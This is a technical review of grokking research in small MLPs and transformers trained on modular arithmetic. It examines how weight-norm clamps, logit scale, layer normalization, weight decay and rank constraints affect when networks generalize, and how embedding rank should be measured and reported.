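| ρ | τ | Onset, p = 59 | Logit scale, p = 59 | Onset, p = 97 | Logit scale, p = 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 3,675 | 23.9 | 1,775 | 31.7 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 12,600 | 34.3 | 6,050 | 43.0 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 6,825 | 26.5 | 3,050 | 35.1 |
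| 1.15 | 1.5 | 4,700 | 23.1 | 2,188 | 31.5 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 3,450 | 20.9 | 1,762 | 29.1 |

For p = 59, raising the norm by 15% delayed onset by 8,925 steps. Truong then interpolated between the results to estimate the onset time at the original effective logit scale of 23.9. The estimate was about 5,170 steps, so restoring the logit scale removed 83% of the delay. For p = 97, it removed 89%.

Multiplying the effective scale by τ gives the size of the network's own logits. For p = 59 and ρ = 1.15, this size was between 34 and 36 at every temperature. These networks had the same weight norm and almost the same logit size at the onset, but they took anywhere from 3,450 to 12,600 steps to reach the onset.

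Truong attributes the delay to saturation of the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. When the effective logits are large, the correct answers on the training data have probabilities close to 1, so the gradients of the loss are small and do little to improve the solution further. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because AdamW divides gradients by their recent size and can partly compensate when they all become small.

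At p = 59, the network memorized its training data in 175 to 200 steps at every temperature, so lower logits shortened almost nothing except the delay between memorization and generalization.

Truong also combined four norms with three temperatures. The effective logit scale explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the onset time at both values of p, compared with about 41% for the norm. Once the logit scale was included, the norm explained only another 1 to 2%. But the logit scale was measured at the onset, so the regression cannot establish the direction of causation. Truong relies on the temperature changes for that.

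The logit scale does not fully determine the timing, either. Two sets of runs with p = 59 had the same effective scale, 19.6, but their norms differed by 10%, and their onsets came at 2,125 and 2,475 steps. The onset changed more when Truong shifted weight from the embedding to the output layer, which left the total norm unchanged and hardly changed the logit scale. As the embedding's norm fell from 21.0 to 8.8, the median onset fell from 3,962 to 1,825 steps, counting only the nine of 12 seeds that generalized. So the timing also depends on how the norm is distributed across layers, which neither the total norm nor the logit scale measures.

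In a transformer without layer normalization, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 at ρ = 1.15 cut the time to onset from 16,112 to 3,462 steps. But the logit scale at onset was 165 in the slowest case and 208 in the much faster run at ρ = 1.00, the opposite of the pattern in the MLP. Truong attributes the reversal to erratic logit growth and doesn't calculate how much of the delay the logit scale explains.

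The logit scale can even have the opposite effect when the norm is free to change. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, multiplied the logits of a freely trained transformer by a constant, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature. At a fixed learning rate, a larger constant made the network generalize sooner. The effect probably reverses because a free network can produce the same effective logits with smaller weights. Weight decay can then shrink the weights further, which Truong's clamp prevents.

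### The norm under squared error

Under squared error, the network learns to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. This target vector has length 1, and for p = 59 the effective logit scale at the onset stayed between 0.93 and 1.04 at every temperature Truong tried. A change in logit scale therefore cannot explain the norm's effect in these runs.

Raising the norm by 15% still delayed the onset, by a factor of 1.9 for p = 59 and 1.7 for p = 97, but for p = 97 two thirds of the extra time was spent on memorization. The clamp in these runs began at step 50, before memorization, while under cross-entropy it began at step 500, after memorization. The size of the norm effect is therefore not directly comparable between the two losses. Truong does not identify the mechanism under squared error, the loss for which Muşat proved the norm-minimization theorem.

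### Four continuations of the same run

Rescaling the weights at every step, as the clamp does, might itself slow generalization. To check, Truong trained each network freely for 800 steps, until it had memorized its data but not yet generalized, and saved the complete state. Four copies continued training from that state, one freely and the others with the norm clamped at its saved value, at 1.15 times that value, and at that value divided by 1.15.

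| Continuation | Further steps to onset, p = 59 | Further steps to onset, p = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower norm | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| Free | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Saved norm | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Higher norm | 24,162 | 21,600 |

The copies at the saved norm and the higher norm went through the same rescaling procedure, but the copy at the higher norm took more than three times as long to generalize. The three clamped copies generalized in the same order for all 12 seeds at both values of p. This is strong evidence that the value of the norm causes the delay, at least in this MLP under cross-entropy. The free copy generalized sooner than the copy at the saved norm because its norm could keep falling.

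The size of the effect is less certain. Judging by its onset time, the p = 59 copy at the saved norm was about 9% above the usual onset norm, which would put the higher-norm copy about 25% above it. In the earlier check, rounding errors sped up generalization at that level, so the true delay at the higher norm may be longer than the table shows.

### What layer normalization changes

Layer normalization largely cancels the size of earlier weights, so it weakens the norm's effect on when a model generalizes. Truong and colleagues clamped one group of weights at a time in an attention model with layer normalization. Holding the unembedding above the norm it usually has when generalization begins delayed generalization at most about twofold, and clamping groups before the normalization had a similar effect. In the model without normalization, a 15% higher total norm delayed generalization elevenfold.

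The weak effect of the unembedding is somewhat surprising, since it acts after the final normalization and should set the logit scale. This may be because layer normalization usually includes trainable scale factors, which can counteract a change in the unembedding. Truong and colleagues suggest instead that no single norm controls the timing because contributions mix in the residual stream.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto tested where normalization matters most by placing it at different points in a one-layer transformer with p = 113. Normalizing only the MLP's input led to the fastest generalization. Normalizing all the inputs to attention helped only slightly, and when only the inputs used to compute the attention weights were normalized, the model did not generalize within 10,000 steps. The four main variants, including the one without normalization, all developed periodic embeddings, which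 appeared earlier in the variants that generalized earlier.

They also measured how much the unnormalized network relied on the length of its MLP inputs. At each step, they recalculated the training loss with those inputs scaled to length 1, without using the result for training. This loss was far above the ordinary training loss during memorization and fell as the network generalized. The memorizing solution seems to rely on activation length more than the later solution does. But activation length is not weight norm, so this result does not support using the total weight norm to measure circuit formation in normalized models.

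### Transformers with bounded activations

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, went further and removed activation length as a way to store information. The experiment used a transformer with p = 113 and dimensions like those of Nanda and colleagues' network. Yildirim scaled the residual stream to length 1 before and after each layer. The unembedding vectors also had length 1, and each logit was 10 times the cosine of the angle between an unembedding vector and the final residual vector, so no logit could exceed 10 in absolute value.

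Doubling all the embeddings or the unembedding does not change the outputs of such a network. The size of the attention and MLP weights still matters, because their outputs are added to a vector of length 1. The design bounds activations and logits but, unlike the clamp, does not fix the total weight norm.

At the lower of two learning rates, the bounded network generalized after 2,400 steps with a weight decay of 1 and after 2,480 steps without weight decay, while an ordinary transformer with layer normalization needed 54,160 steps (all averages over ten seeds). In the bounded networks, test accuracy rose along with training accuracy, so there was no separate period of memorization.

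Yildirim then kept only the five strongest frequencies in the logits. Test accuracy was still 99.98% in the network with layer normalization and 99.96% in the bounded one, which is good evidence that both rely on the same kind of Fourier solution. But their MLP activations did not fit this solution equally well. At each network's best frequency, the expected pattern of sines and cosines explained up to 54% of the variation in activations with layer normalization, 63% in the bounded network without weight decay, and 29% in the bounded network with weight decay.

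The bounded network is a difficult case for a norm proxy. At the lower learning rate, weight decay made almost no difference to when the network generalized, but it did affect how clearly the circuit appeared in the activations. At the higher learning rate, weight decay delayed the average onset of generalization from 820 to 1,560 steps. Its usual benefit disappears when bounds on the activations and logits already provide much of that benefit.

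When Yildirim bounded only the logits, by normalizing the unembedding of the network with layer normalization, the long period of memorization remained. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) separates these constraints more systematically. Without a bound on the residual stream, networks with a normalized unembedding, a logit scale of 10 and weight decay generalized after an average of 9,420 steps. In matched settings where at least some runs generalized with the bound and some without it, those without it took 8 to 37 times as long. But none of the bounded networks that lacked both a normalized unembedding and weight decay generalized within 50,000 steps.

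The benefit also depends on the task. When trained to compose permutations of five objects, Yildirim's bounded networks memorized the training examples but did not generalize with any of the ten seeds, while eight of the ten networks with layer normalization generalized. A constraint that helps a network learn clock circuits can apparently prevent it from learning another kind of circuit.

A softer constraint might show more directly how activation size affects circuit formation. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026) added a penalty that keeps hidden activations near a fixed length. In an MLP with p = 97, they report strong Fourier structure after 2,460 steps with the penalty and 34,200 without it. But elsewhere the paper gives 4,100 steps for the penalized network and says the other network never reached that level. These results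 are too inconsistent to date the circuit precisely. The penalty also changed the rank of the activations and the sharpness of the loss, and Tiwari and colleagues call their evidence correlational.

### Timing and the presence of a circuit

The clamp experiments show that the norm can strongly affect when a network generalizes and still be useless for telling whether it has a circuit, because a clamped run has the same norm after memorization as after generalization. Comparing norms between runs can even be misleading. With a learning rate of 0.001, a typical network held at a norm of 46.4 has not yet generalized at step 1,000, while most networks held at 71.0 have generalized by step 30,000. Judged by its lower norm, the first network would wrongly appear further along in forming a circuit.

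In an ordinary run with weight decay, a falling norm still means the network is moving toward conditions in which it generalizes sooner. Under cross-entropy, much of this effect comes from the size of the logits passed to the loss, so researchers who use the norm to compare runs should also record the logit scale and temperature.

It is also unclear whether a high norm delays circuit formation or cleanup, because neither clamp paper reports when restricted loss falls and when test accuracy improves in runs held at different norms. If restricted loss fell at the same time in these runs but test accuracy improved at different times, the norm would mainly control cleanup. If both shifted together, the norm would probably control circuit formation.

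Such a test would need to account for logit scale, because larger logits can lower restricted loss even when the circuit's share of them stays the same. Also measuring the share of logit variance at the key frequencies would help distinguish circuit growth from a change in overall logit size.

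## How embedding rank changes with training time, normalization and weight decay

If embedding rank is a proxy for circuit formation, it should be low by the time the network generalizes. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) reported roughly this timing in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, largely with the settings of Nanda and colleagues, and tracked the singular values of every weight matrix. Validation loss dropped suddenly at the same time as all the matrices became low-rank.

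The connection between low rank and generalization held with different amounts of data and weight decay. With 30% of the pairs and no weight decay, the network neither generalized nor became low-rank during training. With 90% of the pairs and no weight decay, it did both. That network had a much higher norm than the one that grokked with weight decay, because many of its singular values stayed above 1. Both generalizing networks were therefore low-rank, a similarity that their norms would not have shown.

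Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, extended the claim to a 12-layer MLP that classifies handwritten digits, whose weights also became low-rank as it grokked. Neither work gives numbers for when the loss drops or when the rank falls. The evidence is that the loss and rank curves bend at about the same point, and Yunis and colleagues match the drop in loss to the start of low-rank behavior, not its completion.

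Their measure is the entropy from Roy and Vetterli's definition of effective rank, without the exponential, divided by the full rank of the matrix. Leaving out the exponential changes the shape of the curve. If a matrix goes from 100 equal directions to 10 during training, its effective rank has fallen halfway when it reaches 55, but its entropy has fallen halfway only when the effective rank reaches about 32, later in training.

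### How the audit dates compression

In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong disputes the timing and examines whether the embedding rank at the onset of grokking describes the finished network. The main experiments train an MLP with 128-dimensional learned embeddings and 256 hidden GELU units for 200,000 steps on addition or multiplication modulo 59. Truong clamped the total weight norm at a chosen multiple of the norm at which an unclamped network starts to generalize. Addition used nine multiples from 1.00 to 1.40, and multiplication used seven from 1.05 to 1.35, with six seeds at each.

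The onset is the first step at which median test accuracy reaches 90%. Let $r_{on}$ be the median effective rank at that step, in the squared form, and $r_{end}$ the final rank, averaged over the last tenth of training. The compression time is the first later step t at which

$$r(t) \le r_{end} + 0.1\,(r_{on}-r_{end}).$$

At that point, the rank has completed 90% of the fall that remained at the onset. The compression lag is the number of steps from the onset to that point.

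The definition works only if the rank falls and then settles. Truong therefore excludes any norm level at which the rank drops by less than a quarter of its onset value, and flags runs too short to show when it settles. The audit also requires the final rank to have leveled off, but the paper gives no numerical threshold for this. Averaging over the last 5% or 20% of training instead of the last 10% left the median lags unchanged.

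### Two settings with the same rank at the onset

The clearest example comes from the two lowest norm levels for addition. At the onset, the embedding rank was similar at both levels, about 46 at level 1.00 and about 48 at level 1.05. By the end of training, it was still near 42 at level 1.00 but had fallen to about 12 at level 1.05.

Neither onset value shows much sign of structure. A 59 by 128 matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 47 in the squared form. If the embedding has one row per number, its effective rank in both settings was still close to that of a random matrix when the networks already answered 90% of the test pairs correctly.

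The network whose embedding rank stayed near 42 eventually reached about 99% test accuracy. Truong excludes it from the timing statistics because it never fully generalized or compressed. That is reasonable for dating compression, but the network is one of the paper's most informative results for judging rank as a proxy. It must have some general mechanism for addition to answer 99% of unseen pairs correctly, yet its embedding rank shows almost no sign of one.

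Across the norm levels at which the embedding compressed, Truong reports that the rank at the onset was three to five times the final rank, with a median of 3.3. Some examples in the paper fall outside that range. Rank fell from about 50 to about 7 in the settings that generalized fastest, and from about 10 to about 4 in the slowest.

In Truong's paper, the rank correlation between norm level and embedding rank was about −0.97 at the onset and −1.0 at the end, so both measurements put the settings in almost the same order. These correlations don't support Truong's statement that measuring the rank at the onset also inverts the trend across norm levels. Measuring at the onset is misleading mainly because it exaggerates the rank and hides the one setting that never compresses.

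The exaggeration also appears without the clamp. When Truong let ordinary weight decay set the norm, the median rank fell from 37 at the onset to 18 for addition, from 35 to 18 for multiplication, and from 23 to 3 for parity (deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones). Stable rank was less exaggerated. In the addition runs, it was 1.4 to 1.7 times too high at the onset, while effective rank was 2.5 to 2.6 times too high.

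Truong doesn't identify a published study that drew a wrong conclusion from a single reading at the onset, and says that careful earlier work tracked rank throughout training. The audit shows that relying on a single reading is unsafe, but it doesn't show that this has caused many errors in the literature.

### The compression lag

The median lag was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to reach the onset. The length of the lag depends on how close the rank must be to its final value to count as compressed. The lag is about 25,000 steps on both tasks if the rank must complete 95% of its remaining fall, and about 11,000 if 80% is enough. Truong therefore claims only that the lag is at least 10,000 steps.

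Networks with higher norms reached the onset later, with rank correlations of 0.85 for addition and 0.90 for multiplication. Compression time correlated only weakly with the norm, at 0.29 and 0.18. In an earlier analysis with four or five norm levels, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.40, which suggested that one process set both times. Truong withdrew that interpretation after adding more levels.

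Truong repeated the experiment on a one-layer transformer without layer normalization, using three seeds per setting. The embedding rank at the onset was typically 1.34 times the final rank under the clamp and 1.36 times without it. For the unembedding, the ratios were 1.48 and 1.38. The median lag was about 27,000 steps, a rough estimate because only 16 of the 21 clamped runs reached 90% test accuracy and several norm levels had only one usable seed.

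All these lags come from clamped runs, and the clamp may have lengthened them, because it cancels the weight decay that would otherwise shrink unused directions. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, which trained with ordinary weight decay, the rank of $W_{in}$ fell fastest only about 900 steps after the onset. This delay is not directly comparable to the others, because it was measured on a different matrix and at a different point in the fall in rank. Even so, a lag of 10,000 steps is probably not typical of ordinary training.

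The disagreement with Yunis and colleagues is thus smaller than it looks. They match the drop in validation loss to the start of compression, while Truong dates the point where compression is nearly complete. Rank could start falling when validation loss drops and finish thousands of steps later. The different formulas probably don't explain the disagreement, because Yunis and colleagues leave out both the squaring and the exponential, which should make compression appear later in their results, not earlier.

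A more important gap is that Truong did not measure the circuit. The final rank of 7 is roughly what three or four clocks need. At the onset, when the rank was 48, the network could already have been relying on those few clocks, with many unused directions, or it could have been using many clocks and later dropped most of them. The lag would measure cleanup after the circuit had formed in the first case, while in the second the circuit would still be changing. Logit attribution could distinguish these cases, as it did for the timing of restricted and excluded loss in Mehendale and Chopra's runs.

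### The effect of layer normalization

To find out what determines the lag, Truong compared three models under ordinary weight decay: the MLP, a transformer without layer normalization, and the same transformer with layer normalization added. For each model, Truong calculated the share of the total fall in embedding rank that had happened by the onset,

$$\frac{r_{init}-r_{on}}{r_{init}-r_{end}},$$

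where $r_{init}$ is the rank before training. The share was 0.66 in the MLP and 0.87 in the transformer without normalization. Adding layer normalization reduced it to 0.25, so most of the compression now came after generalization. The rank at the onset was about 1.5 times the final rank in the MLP and in the plain transformer, and 3.2 times in the normalized one.

These figures imply that the two transformers ended with embeddings of similar rank. If both started at about 47, the rank of a random embedding, the plain transformer's rank was about 15 at the onset and 10 at the end, and the normalized one's was about 38 and 12. These estimates are rough because the shares and ratios summarize several runs. Still, someone who measured rank only at the onset would conclude that layer normalization produces a far more complex embedding, when it mostly delays the compression.

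In the normalized transformer, the norm also grew after the onset while the embedding rank fell, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between them. In the plain transformer, the two tended to move together, with a correlation of +0.70.

Truong then tested one possible explanation, that a network ignoring the length of its embedding vectors can answer correctly before the embedding has compressed. The test used a transformer that rescaled each embedding vector to a standard size but had no other normalization. Truong decided beforehand to accept the explanation only if the share of compression completed by the onset was below 0.40 and the correlation between norm and rank after the onset was below −0.30. The correlation was −0.56, but the share was 0.90, so Truong rejected the explanation. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, has trainable scale factors and acts at several points in the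 network, and any of these differences could be responsible.

The normalization experiment used one small task, few seeds and at most 60,000 training steps. The drop from 0.87 to 0.25 is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain.

### When the final rank is not final

Some of Truong's freely trained MLPs compressed twice. With a weight decay of 0.5, the weakest in that comparison, the embedding rank was about 22 at the onset and stayed there for a while. Much later, the total weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. This second compression is a different event from the late collapse of test accuracy that Prakash and Martin observed, and Truong does not report what happened to accuracy during it.

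The second fall in rank affects every quantity that depends on the final rank. If training had stopped on the plateau, the rank at the onset would have looked final, and the share of compression completed by the onset would have been about 100%. With an initial rank of 47 and a final rank of 4, the share is 58%. Checking whether the rank had leveled off would not have caught the problem, because the rank was level on the plateau.

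Truong also tested and rejected a law proposed in the audit, that an embedding's norm predicts how far it will eventually compress. In the clamped MLP, the final rank fell steadily as the norm level rose, with a correlation of −1.0 on both tasks. In the clamped transformer, the correlation was only +0.14 for the embedding, and for the activations it was +0.82, the opposite of the MLP result.

The law also failed for the MLP once the norm was free to change. Without the clamp, the correlation between final rank and final norm was +0.4, whereas under the clamp lower norms went with higher final ranks. Truong emphasizes weaker evidence, that the final rank rose with stronger weight decay when the norm was free, and calls this a reversal. But stronger decay usually means a lower norm, so this result alone would be compatible with the law.

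Increasing weight decay does not have a consistent effect on the final rank, either. Yunis found that stronger decay lowered the effective rank of the weights in four larger networks, for images, speech and text, until the highest settings made the weights collapse. In Truong's small MLPs, stronger decay went with a higher final rank. This may be partly because the second fall in rank happened under weak decay and left an unusually low rank. When two runs use different weight decay, a lower embedding rank in one is therefore weak evidence that its circuit is simpler or more complete.

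### A stable embedding under weak weight decay

In some networks, the embedding rank hardly changes. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, studied a two-layer ReLU MLP on tasks modulo 97. They tracked the rank of the embedding matrix E, of the first-layer matrix W that reads it, and of the product EW. They used the Adam optimizer with weight decay of 0.001 and 0.005, far below the value of 1 common in grokking experiments.

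AlquBoj and colleagues found that the rank of W dropped early, while the training loss was falling, then leveled off and dropped again as the network generalized. The rank of EW also fell in all three of their training setups, while the rank of E stayed largely stable throughout. Their trained embeddings for addition and multiplication had clear frequency peaks, so an embedding can apparently acquire periodic structure without a matching fall in rank. They conclude that changes in rank do not by themselves explain grokking.

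The paper does not give a formula for rank, which makes the result harder to interpret. If rank means the number of singular values above a tiny cutoff, it could stay nearly the same while most of the embedding's weight moved into a few directions. Effective rank would have fallen in that case.

The initial size of the weights is another possible explanation. AlquBoj and colleagues note that the largest singular value of the embedding matrix E typically starts out much larger than that of the next layer's matrix W. A learned pattern of a given size therefore stands out less against the random starting weights in E than in W. Ranks continued to change after generalization in only one of their setups, which raised the embedding's learning rate tenfold.

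Weak weight decay probably also matters, but its effect depends on how the optimizer applies it. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 700 steps. AlquBoj and colleagues used a decay parameter of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01 in their comparison of optimizers. With those settings, the same rule would take about 69,000 steps to halve the weight, so the random directions of the embedding would survive for most of training. If the optimizer instead adds the decay to the gradient, as Adam originally did, unused weights could shrink much faster.

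AlquBoj and colleagues attribute the falling rank of the product to an indirect effect of weight decay. Of all pairs of matrices with the same product, the pair with the smallest combined penalty satisfies

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\lVert E\rVert_F^2+\lVert W\rVert_F^2\bigr)=\lVert EW\rVert_*,$$

where the right side is the product's nuclear norm. Penalizing the two matrices separately therefore also favors a low-rank product. But at this minimum, the singular values of E are the square roots of those of the product, so the embedding should become low-rank too. A stable embedding suggests that these networks had not come close to the minimum, and the nuclear norm can be only part of the explanation.

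Truong treats the stable embedding as an unresolved difference between setups. Weak decay usually allows a high norm, so the proposed law would have predicted strong compression, but AlquBoj and colleagues found the opposite.

The product EW may be a better proxy than the embedding E alone. E affects the next layer only through W, so rescaling between the two matrices can change the rank of E but not of EW. Any solution that uses few directions would still lower the rank of EW, whether or not it is a circuit.

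### Comparing shares of compression

Truong's figure of 0.87 appears to conflict with Mehendale and Chopra's result, in which transformers had completed only 37% of their fall in effective rank by the onset. Both groups used transformers of similar design but measured different things.

| Runs | Matrix | Form of effective rank | Start of the fall | Accuracy at onset | Share before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
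| Truong, without layer normalization | Embedding | Squared | Before training | 90% | 87% |
| Truong, with layer normalization | Embedding | Squared | Before training | 90% | 25% |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Embedding | Original | Before training | 95% | 78% |
| Mehendale and Chopra | $W_{in}$ | Original | Before training | 95% | 69% |
| Mehendale and Chopra | $W_{in}$ | Original | Step 4,000 | 95% | 37% |

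The largest source of difference between the two studies is the starting point of the measurement. A share measured from before training includes the early decay of the random starting weights. Over the whole of training, the embedding's share is 87% in one study and 78% in the other, which is close given their remaining differences.

Those differences partly cancel. The squared form usually falls earlier than the original, which should raise Truong's share. The 95% accuracy threshold puts the onset somewhat later than a 90% threshold would, which should raise Mehendale and Chopra's share. The studies also used different primes and training lengths.

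Despite the agreement, we can't treat 87% as a measure of how complete the circuit was at the onset, because Truong's figure includes any early decay unrelated to the circuit. We can't tell how large that decay is without a separate baseline after memorization.

### What a rank reading must report

An effective rank is hard to interpret without knowing the matrix, the formula and the value for a random matrix of the same shape. An effective rank of 48 could indicate strong compression in an embedding with 1,000 rows, but random weights would give the same value in Truong's MLP. The rank just after memorization is a useful second baseline because it separates some of the early decay from later changes.

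Researchers also need to report the training step at which they measured the rank, the number of steps since the onset, and the accuracy threshold that defines the onset. To call a rank final, they have to show that it was stable over a long period and say how long training continued afterwards. A short plateau isn't enough, as the double compression under weak decay shows. If the rank was still falling when training stopped, the last value is only an upper limit on where it might have settled.

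Researchers comparing runs should report the type and placement of normalization, the optimizer, the learning rate, and the weight decay parameter and how the optimizer applies it. They should also record the weight norm over time and say whether they held it fixed. Runs with different settings can compress at different times even if their circuits formed at the same time, so comparing full curves is safer than comparing values at the onset. Researchers should also show individual seeds, because a median can hide a run that never compressed.

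Finally, a reading of embedding rank should include a count of the directions the outputs depend on, such as Mehendale and Chopra's output direction count. If that count is already near 10 when the effective rank is 48, most of the embedding's directions are left over from earlier training. If the count is also near 48, the network still depends on those directions, and a later fall in rank would mean its mechanism has changed.

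## Experiments that impose low rank, and networks that never generalize

The rank of a network's weights usually falls around the time the network generalizes, but the fall could be a cause or a by-product of generalization. Yunis suggests that a network first memorizes its training data, and that weight decay then pushes it toward generalization by lowering the rank of its weights. If so, lowering the rank early should make the network generalize sooner. But the rank may instead fall because the network already has a circuit and no longer needs its leftover directions. Researchers can test these explanations by imposing low rank themselves. They can also check whether networks that memorize but never generalize reach low rank too, in which case low rank isn't a sign of a circuit.

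### Rank caps in the transformer

Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one matrix at a time, from the first training step to the last. They replaced the matrix with a product,

$$W = AB,$$

where A has r columns and B has r rows, so W can never have a rank above r. They chose the starting values so that the entries of AB had the same variance as those of an ordinary W.

Writing a matrix as a product changes how it trains even when r is large enough to allow full rank, because the optimizer updates A and B instead of W. Mehendale and Chopra therefore compared each cap with a factorized control, a network with the same product form but r = 128, which imposes no limit. The table shows results for five seeds per row, with the onset averaged over the runs that grokked.

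| Factorized matrix | Cap on rank | Runs that grokked | Mean onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| $W_{in}$ | None (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| $W_{in}$ | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| $W_{in}$ | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| $W_{in}$ | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| $W_{in}$ | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | None (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
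| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished transformer needs only about 13 directions of $W_{in}$ and eight of its embedding. Every cap except the cap of 8 on $W_{in}$ therefore allows roughly enough directions for the finished solution, and most allow more than enough. But 15 of the 20 networks with a capped embedding failed to grok, so a network apparently needs more directions to learn the circuit than to run it.

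Three capped rows have shorter onsets than their control, but they don't show that low rank helps. Two of them, $W_{in}$ at a cap of 8 and the embedding at a cap of 32, had only one successful run each. At a cap of 24, the four successful embedding runs averaged 16,312 steps against 18,050 for the control, but that average excludes the failed run. The embedding results are erratic, since a cap of 32 did much worse than a cap of 24. With five seeds per row, the exact effect of each cap is uncertain. Some failed runs might have generalized with more training, because the main transformer runs lasted only 25,000 steps and the embedding control needed 18,050 on average.

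Whatever the cap, the capped matrix ended with an effective rank between 8 and 12, like its control. The networks with an embedding cap of 16 answered only 12% of the test pairs correctly on average, while the controls answered all of them, yet the final effective rank of the embeddings did not distinguish the two groups.

Weight decay explains why the embedding compresses in both groups. Penalizing two factors separately also penalizes the nuclear norm of their product, as in the analysis by AlquBoj and colleagues. With a decay parameter of 1, this pushes strongly toward low rank, whether or not the network has learned to add. The control therefore leaves the maximum rank unchanged but adds pressure toward low rank. Both controls grokked later than the ordinary transformer, and Mehendale and Chopra think the nuclear-norm penalty may account for the slowdown.

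### How factorization can mislead

In the MLP, factorization speeds up the onset instead. Writing the first layer as a full-rank product brought it forward from 12,483 to 1,667 steps, and on two further tasks it came about seven and eight times sooner. Mehendale and Chopra point to earlier theory showing that factorizing a matrix in a linear network changes its updates in a way that resembles combining an adaptive learning rate with momentum. The MLP's weight decay is only 0.01, so the rank penalty that comes with factorization is negligible.

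With its rank capped at 32, the network began to grok at 4,133 steps. This took two and a half times as long as the factorized control but only a third as long as the ordinary MLP. Without the factorized control, the speedup over the MLP would look like strong evidence that low rank causes grokking. Networks capped at 16 or below did not grok within 100,000 steps.

The factorized control, the fastest-grokking MLP in the experiment, also began to generalize before its rank declined. After a dip to 77 near step 330, its effective rank rose to its maximum of 106 at the onset of grokking and fell afterwards.

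These delays are weaker evidence than the results of the transformer caps, because the ordinary MLP's circuit uses nearly all of its 128 directions. Each frequency needs four directions in the first layer, so a cap of 32 leaves room for about eight frequencies instead of the usual 45. The capped networks still reached 99.5% test accuracy, probably with a different, smaller set of clocks. The cap may have delayed them because it forced them into an unusual solution, rather than because low rank is harmful in general.

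### A penalty instead of a cap

A nuclear-norm penalty lowers rank without factorizing the matrix or setting a hard limit. Mehendale and Chopra penalized the MLP's first weight matrix, $W_1$, by adding $\lambda\lVert W_1\rVert_*$ to the loss from the start of training. With $\lambda = 10^{-7}$, effective rank at step 11,500 was 78.5, compared with 115.9 without the penalty. The penalized network had therefore compressed well before it generalized, but it began to generalize later, at step 16,200 instead of 12,700.

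The rank then rose again, reaching 100.7 by the end of training, close to the 104.9 of the network without a penalty. This makes sense if the circuit needs many directions and the network had to rebuild some that the penalty had removed, although nobody attributed the logits during these runs.

Penalties of a third of this strength or less changed the onset by about 100 steps. At three and ten times the strength, the networks learned nothing, but the effective rank of $W_1$ ended at opposite extremes. At three times the strength it collapsed to 1.2. At ten times it was 110.8, presumably because the weights had shrunk to small values without structure.

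The narrow usable range may explain some disagreement about low-rank penalties. Notsawo and colleagues found that a nuclear-norm penalty produced grokking in a ReLU MLP trained on modular addition. For a low-rank solution, they recommend using the smallest penalty that works and training long after the network fits its data. Their finding concerns whether a penalty can eventually lead to generalization, while Mehendale and Chopra asked whether it does so sooner than ordinary training.

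### Compressing activations after memorization

The caps and the penalty apply from step 0, so they could interfere with early learning in a way that later compression would not. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) applies compression only after the network has memorized the training examples. The experiments cover modular addition, modular division and permutation composition, with 30% of the examples used for training.

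The penalty acts on hidden activations instead of weights. For each hidden layer, let $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of its activations along their principal directions, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation. The layer's penalty is the variance outside the top d* directions,

$$\sum_{j>d^*}\mu_j,$$

and Kazanskii measures the result by the participation ratio $(\sum_j\mu_j)^2/\sum_j\mu_j^2$, which, like effective rank, equals k when k directions have equal variance and the rest have none.

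An ordinary MLP learning addition needed about 362,000 steps to reach a strict accuracy criterion. With the penalty switched on at step 2,000, the best settings needed about 7,000. Starting the penalty at step 500 or 1,000 gave slower and more variable results, and starting it after step 4,000 gave progressively less benefit. Targets of eight directions or fewer worked worse than targets of 16 to 64.

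This is the clearest evidence that compression can help, and the dependence on timing fits the failures of caps imposed from the start. But it isn't clear that the lower dimensionality produces the gain. A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations, since halving them all cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the participation ratio. Shrinking the activations can also shrink the logits, and in Truong's experiments at a fixed weight norm, smaller logits alone made networks generalize much sooner. The fastest results came with d* = 64, the loosest target, which also suggests that something other than a very low dimension matters.

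In the runs without the penalty, the participation ratio of the deepest layer had halved by about step 15,000 to 25,000, while generalization came at 250,000 to 500,000 steps. Kazanskii concludes that collapse precedes grokking. Because the gap is so long, the halving gives little information about when the circuit formed. Kazanskii also describes a sharp collapse near the transition, which may be a later stage of the same decline.

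### Mixing activations between examples

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, a different paper from the norm-clamp study, went the other way and tried to prevent compression. They trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the pairs modulo 97 and tracked the vector that the unembedding reads. If $p_k$ is the share of this vector's variance along its k-th principal direction, and d = 128 is its length, the normalized spectral entropy is

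$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln d}.$$

This measure is the logarithm of an effective rank, divided by the logarithm's maximum value. During training it fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at the onset, defined here as 99% test accuracy. That is equivalent to going from 44 equally strong directions to 19.

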